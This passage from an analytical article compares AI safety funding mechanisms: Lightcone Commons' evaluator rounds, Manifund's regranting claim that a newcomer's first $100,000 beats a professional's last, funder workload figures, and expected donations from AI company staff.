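The seven evaluators could earn much more than Lightspeed's did. If donors divided all $20 million equally among the seven evaluators' recommendations, each evaluator would receive about $57,000, compared with the flat $20,000 Lightspeed paid. Habryka expects a new evaluator to spend at least 60 to 80 hours on the first round. In practice the payments will be uneven, because each evaluator's fee depends on how much money donors entrust to them. This rewards evaluators for explaining their choices well to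 donors, which is useful if donors can tell a good explanation from a merely persuasive one.

### Faster grants and the first round

Lightspeed's venture grants have returned as direct grants. A donor gives a grantor a budget to spend immediately and decides how much checking each grant needs before payment. If the grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 awarded to that project in the next round goes back into the grantor's budget. If the project narrowly misses the cut, donors can still refund part of the grant to the grantor, who then need not lose the full amount.

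In the long run, Habryka wants most successful applicants to receive some money within one or two weeks. But he limited direct grants in the first round, so most applicants had to wait for the main decision.

That wait was no shorter than in 2023, when Lightspeed promised most applicants an answer in 30 to 60 days. Applications to Lightcone Commons closed on 23 August 2026. Habryka promised recommendations by about 23 October, and recipients could expect the money within another month. One commenter calculated that applicants would wait two to five months for a decision and called this slower than other major funders.

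Habryka replied that later rounds would not close to applications so early and that the wait would average about two months. After the second round he hoped to switch to monthly rounds, which he thought would cut the average wait to two or three weeks. But under the schedule in his post, someone who applied on 24 August would wait five months for an answer, until around 23 January.

According to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, the first round's grants had been decided and a report on them was online by 14 November. The decision therefore came at most about three weeks after the target date, and possibly on time.

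By then the platform was also taking applications for a fund focused on epistemics. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* names the sponsor as Ought, which had received the Future Fund's $5 million regrant in 2022. People who apply through this fund also enter the standard round. Habryka had decided not to run special rounds himself but let donors promote subjects they cared about.

Lightcone Commons may disclose less than Manifund. Lightcone Commons' *Apply* lets donors decide whether to announce their grants, and evaluators decide whether to publish their rankings and the amounts projects received. This suits applicants who need some privacy, but unless donors and evaluators publish their reasons, outsiders could again see awards without learning what the money was for, as happened with much of Lightspeed's list.

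### Is a newcomer's first $100,000 better spent?

Some donors ask why they should trust part-time regrantors rather than an organisation with full-time grantmakers. Manifund answers that "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k". It argues that every grantmaker has a limited network and area of expertise, so someone with different contacts can notice a few good projects that the professional would miss.

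The comparison is between a newcomer's best finds and a professional's weakest grants. A newcomer with $100,000 can fund the two or three best projects they know, while a professional with $5 million must find many more after funding their own best. The newcomer's grants can therefore be better in this comparison even if the professional is the better judge.

Suppose the professional's first $100,000 has a value of 1. Let *r* be the value of the professional's last $100,000, and *q* the value of the newcomer's first. Some of the newcomer's projects might have received the professional's money anyway. If these make up a share *s* of the newcomer's spending, the professional saves that money and can spend it on further projects worth about *r*. The gain from giving $100,000 to the newcomer instead of the professional is then:

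*gain = (1 − s) × (q − r)*

If the professional's last $100,000 is 40% as good as their first, the formula gives these results:

| Share the professional would have funded anyway | Newcomer's first $100K is 60% as good | Newcomer's first $100K is 30% as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +20% | −10% |
| 50% | +10% | −5% |
| 80% | +4% | −2% |

The gains and losses are percentages of the value of the professional's first $100,000. A newcomer who knows the same projects as the professional is less useful, but not harmful, provided the professional notices and spends the money elsewhere. A newcomer with bad judgement causes a loss, which is larger if they have a different network, because the professional would not have funded the same mistakes.

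How quickly a professional grantmaker's grants get worse as the budget grows depends on whether money or time is scarcer. In 2023, Habryka had identified at least $15 million of grants he considered good enough, far more than Lightspeed could pay for. Mowshowitz would likewise have been happy to give vastly more money to his choices in SFF's 2026 round. When good projects are waiting for money, the professional's last $100,000 is still valuable, so a newcomer would have to choose nearly as well to do as much good with it.

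The newcomer is more likely to outperform a professional who has plenty of money but little time. The professional may add $100,000 to a grant for an established organisation because that takes less work than finding four people who need $25,000 each. Becker's grant to ChinaTalk is an example: Open Philanthropy liked the project but apparently had no time to consider such a small grant.

It is harder to show that "many people" can do this. Manifund's best grants came from a small group it had selected, and the Future Fund's experience suggests that many people given budgets will not use them. Manifund's regrantors also sometimes chose projects that any professional would know. In the 2025 cycle, four established organisations received 36% of the money.

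Manifund also counts training new grantmakers as a benefit. It cites Becker, who became a regrantor in 2023 and by 2025 was on the technical staff of METR, which measures what AI systems can do. He also co-authored some of METR's most discussed research. Regranting may have helped him, but someone with his abilities might well have found such a job anyway.

A fair test would cover everything that a random sample of new regrantors funded with their first $100,000. Perhaps two years later, reviewers who did not know who had funded each project would compare the results with those of the last grants that professional funders had approved. If the regrants did no better on average, Manifund's claim would be wrong for those regrantors. If professionals would have funded nearly all the same projects at about the same time, the regrantors might have chosen well but would have added little.

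Lightcone Commons could run a quicker version. Each evaluator ranks projects in the order they would fund them, so the last $100,000 goes to the projects just above the point where the money runs out. The evaluators could rank a sample of new regrantors' projects without knowing who had backed them. If most fell below that point, the evaluators would disagree with Manifund's comparison. This would test the evaluators' opinions rather than the projects' results, and they might undervalue projects that only a regrantor knows well.

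### What would $100 million require?

Manifund also argues that regranting can grow more easily than a foundation, which has to hire, train and manage its grantmakers. The running table of AI safety funders gives enough figures to compare their workloads:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants | Staff | Money per grant | Grants per employee | Money per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | 226 | 70 | $1.8M | 3 | $5.7M |
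| SFF | $35M | 89 | 8 | $393K | 11 | $4.4M |
| Manifund | $6M | 234 | 1 | $26K | 234 | $6.0M |

Many of these figures are best guesses from public information. Coefficient Giving's total leaves out unpublished grants, and Manifund's seems to include gifts and investments that regrantors did not choose. The staff numbers leave out volunteers and are probably more recent than the grants.

Even so, Manifund gave away about as much per employee as Coefficient Giving did. It made more grants per employee because the regrantors who choose its projects are not on its payroll. Thirteen regrantors each working five hours a month would together do less than half of one full-time job. Manifund's one employee would have had about one working day per grant for legal checks, payments, fundraising and the website, leaving almost no time to follow up on results.

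Giving away $100 million in budgets of $100,000 would require 1,000 regrantors, about 77 times as many as Manifund had in 2025. Manifund's more ambitious plan for 2026 has only 35. At Manifund's average grant size, the regrantors would make roughly 3,900 grants. Manifund would need about 17 employees at its current workload, compared with about 18 for Coefficient Giving to give away the same amount. Manifund would therefore save little on paid staff, and it would still have to find 1,000 people with good judgement who would work without pay.

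Bigger budgets would reduce the number of regrantors needed. A hundred regrantors could distribute $100 million with $1 million each, close to the average budget in the Future Fund's programme. But Manifund's argument is about a person's first $100,000. Someone with $1 million has to keep looking for projects after funding the best ones they know, and a volunteer with a demanding job may instead give larger grants to familiar organisations.

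Lightcone Commons could reach $100 million a year more easily. It would need four rounds of $25 million, the top of Habryka's range for the first round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports twelve evaluators in that year's single round. If most of SFF's $35 million passed through them, each was responsible for about $2.9 million. Seven evaluators sharing $20 million would each handle about the same amount, and a $25 million round would need about nine. However, SFF's evaluators did this once a year, and Lightcone Commons wants its evaluators to do it every quarter.

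Neither calculation shows that there are enough good projects. Lightcone Commons can easily fund projects further down an evaluator's list, but the evaluator still has to judge whether those projects deserve the money.

### Money from AI company staff

The supply of money may soon grow much faster than either programme. The same table implies that the listed funders will give about $1.8 billion in 2026, up from roughly $550 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving accounts for $1 billion of that, and Lightcone Commons and Manifund together for $26 million, or about 1.5%. These projections are rough and count some money twice, but most of the new giving clearly goes through larger institutions.

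Mowshowitz expects further donations from people who can sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. *Funding Anthropalypse*, an essay adapted for the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that more than $37 billion from the two companies "could be in play next year". This is a speculative estimate of potential donations, much of which could go to other causes or stay in people's accounts. If 1% went to AI safety, that would be $370 million, enough to give 3,700 regrantors $100,000 each.

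The essay advises groups seeking this money to make their excellence easy for outsiders to recognise, so that the evaluators and donors whom lab employees already trust will recommend them. This is sensible advice for applicants, but donors who rely too heavily on such signals will miss the projects regranting is supposed to find. Mowshowitz fears that, by default, new donors will choose safe and well-known organisations, overlook small or unusual projects, or take years to give the money away. They will also be busy and may worry that friends will treat them as a source of funding.

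He thinks Lightcone Commons can help because it lets donors compare evaluators, see where their money would go and leave the logistics to the platform. He will earn a fee from any money donors direct through him, so he has an interest in its success, but the problems he describes predate the platform. A donor who trusts one evaluator could finish in a few hours, but that evaluator would then have to find the unusual projects and may be just as short of time.

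Some of this money may pass through Manifund's self-funded regranting, which Manifund first tried with a programme of very small grants run by Leo Gao. Lab employees often know which researchers do good work and which need money. But they may be less willing to fund people who want to restrict their employers, such as campaigners for a pause in AI development.

Manifund expects good opportunities to be scarcer than money when these donations arrive. If so, a regrantor could do more good by persuading someone like Long to ask for funding than by adding another $100,000 to a project that several donors already want to support.
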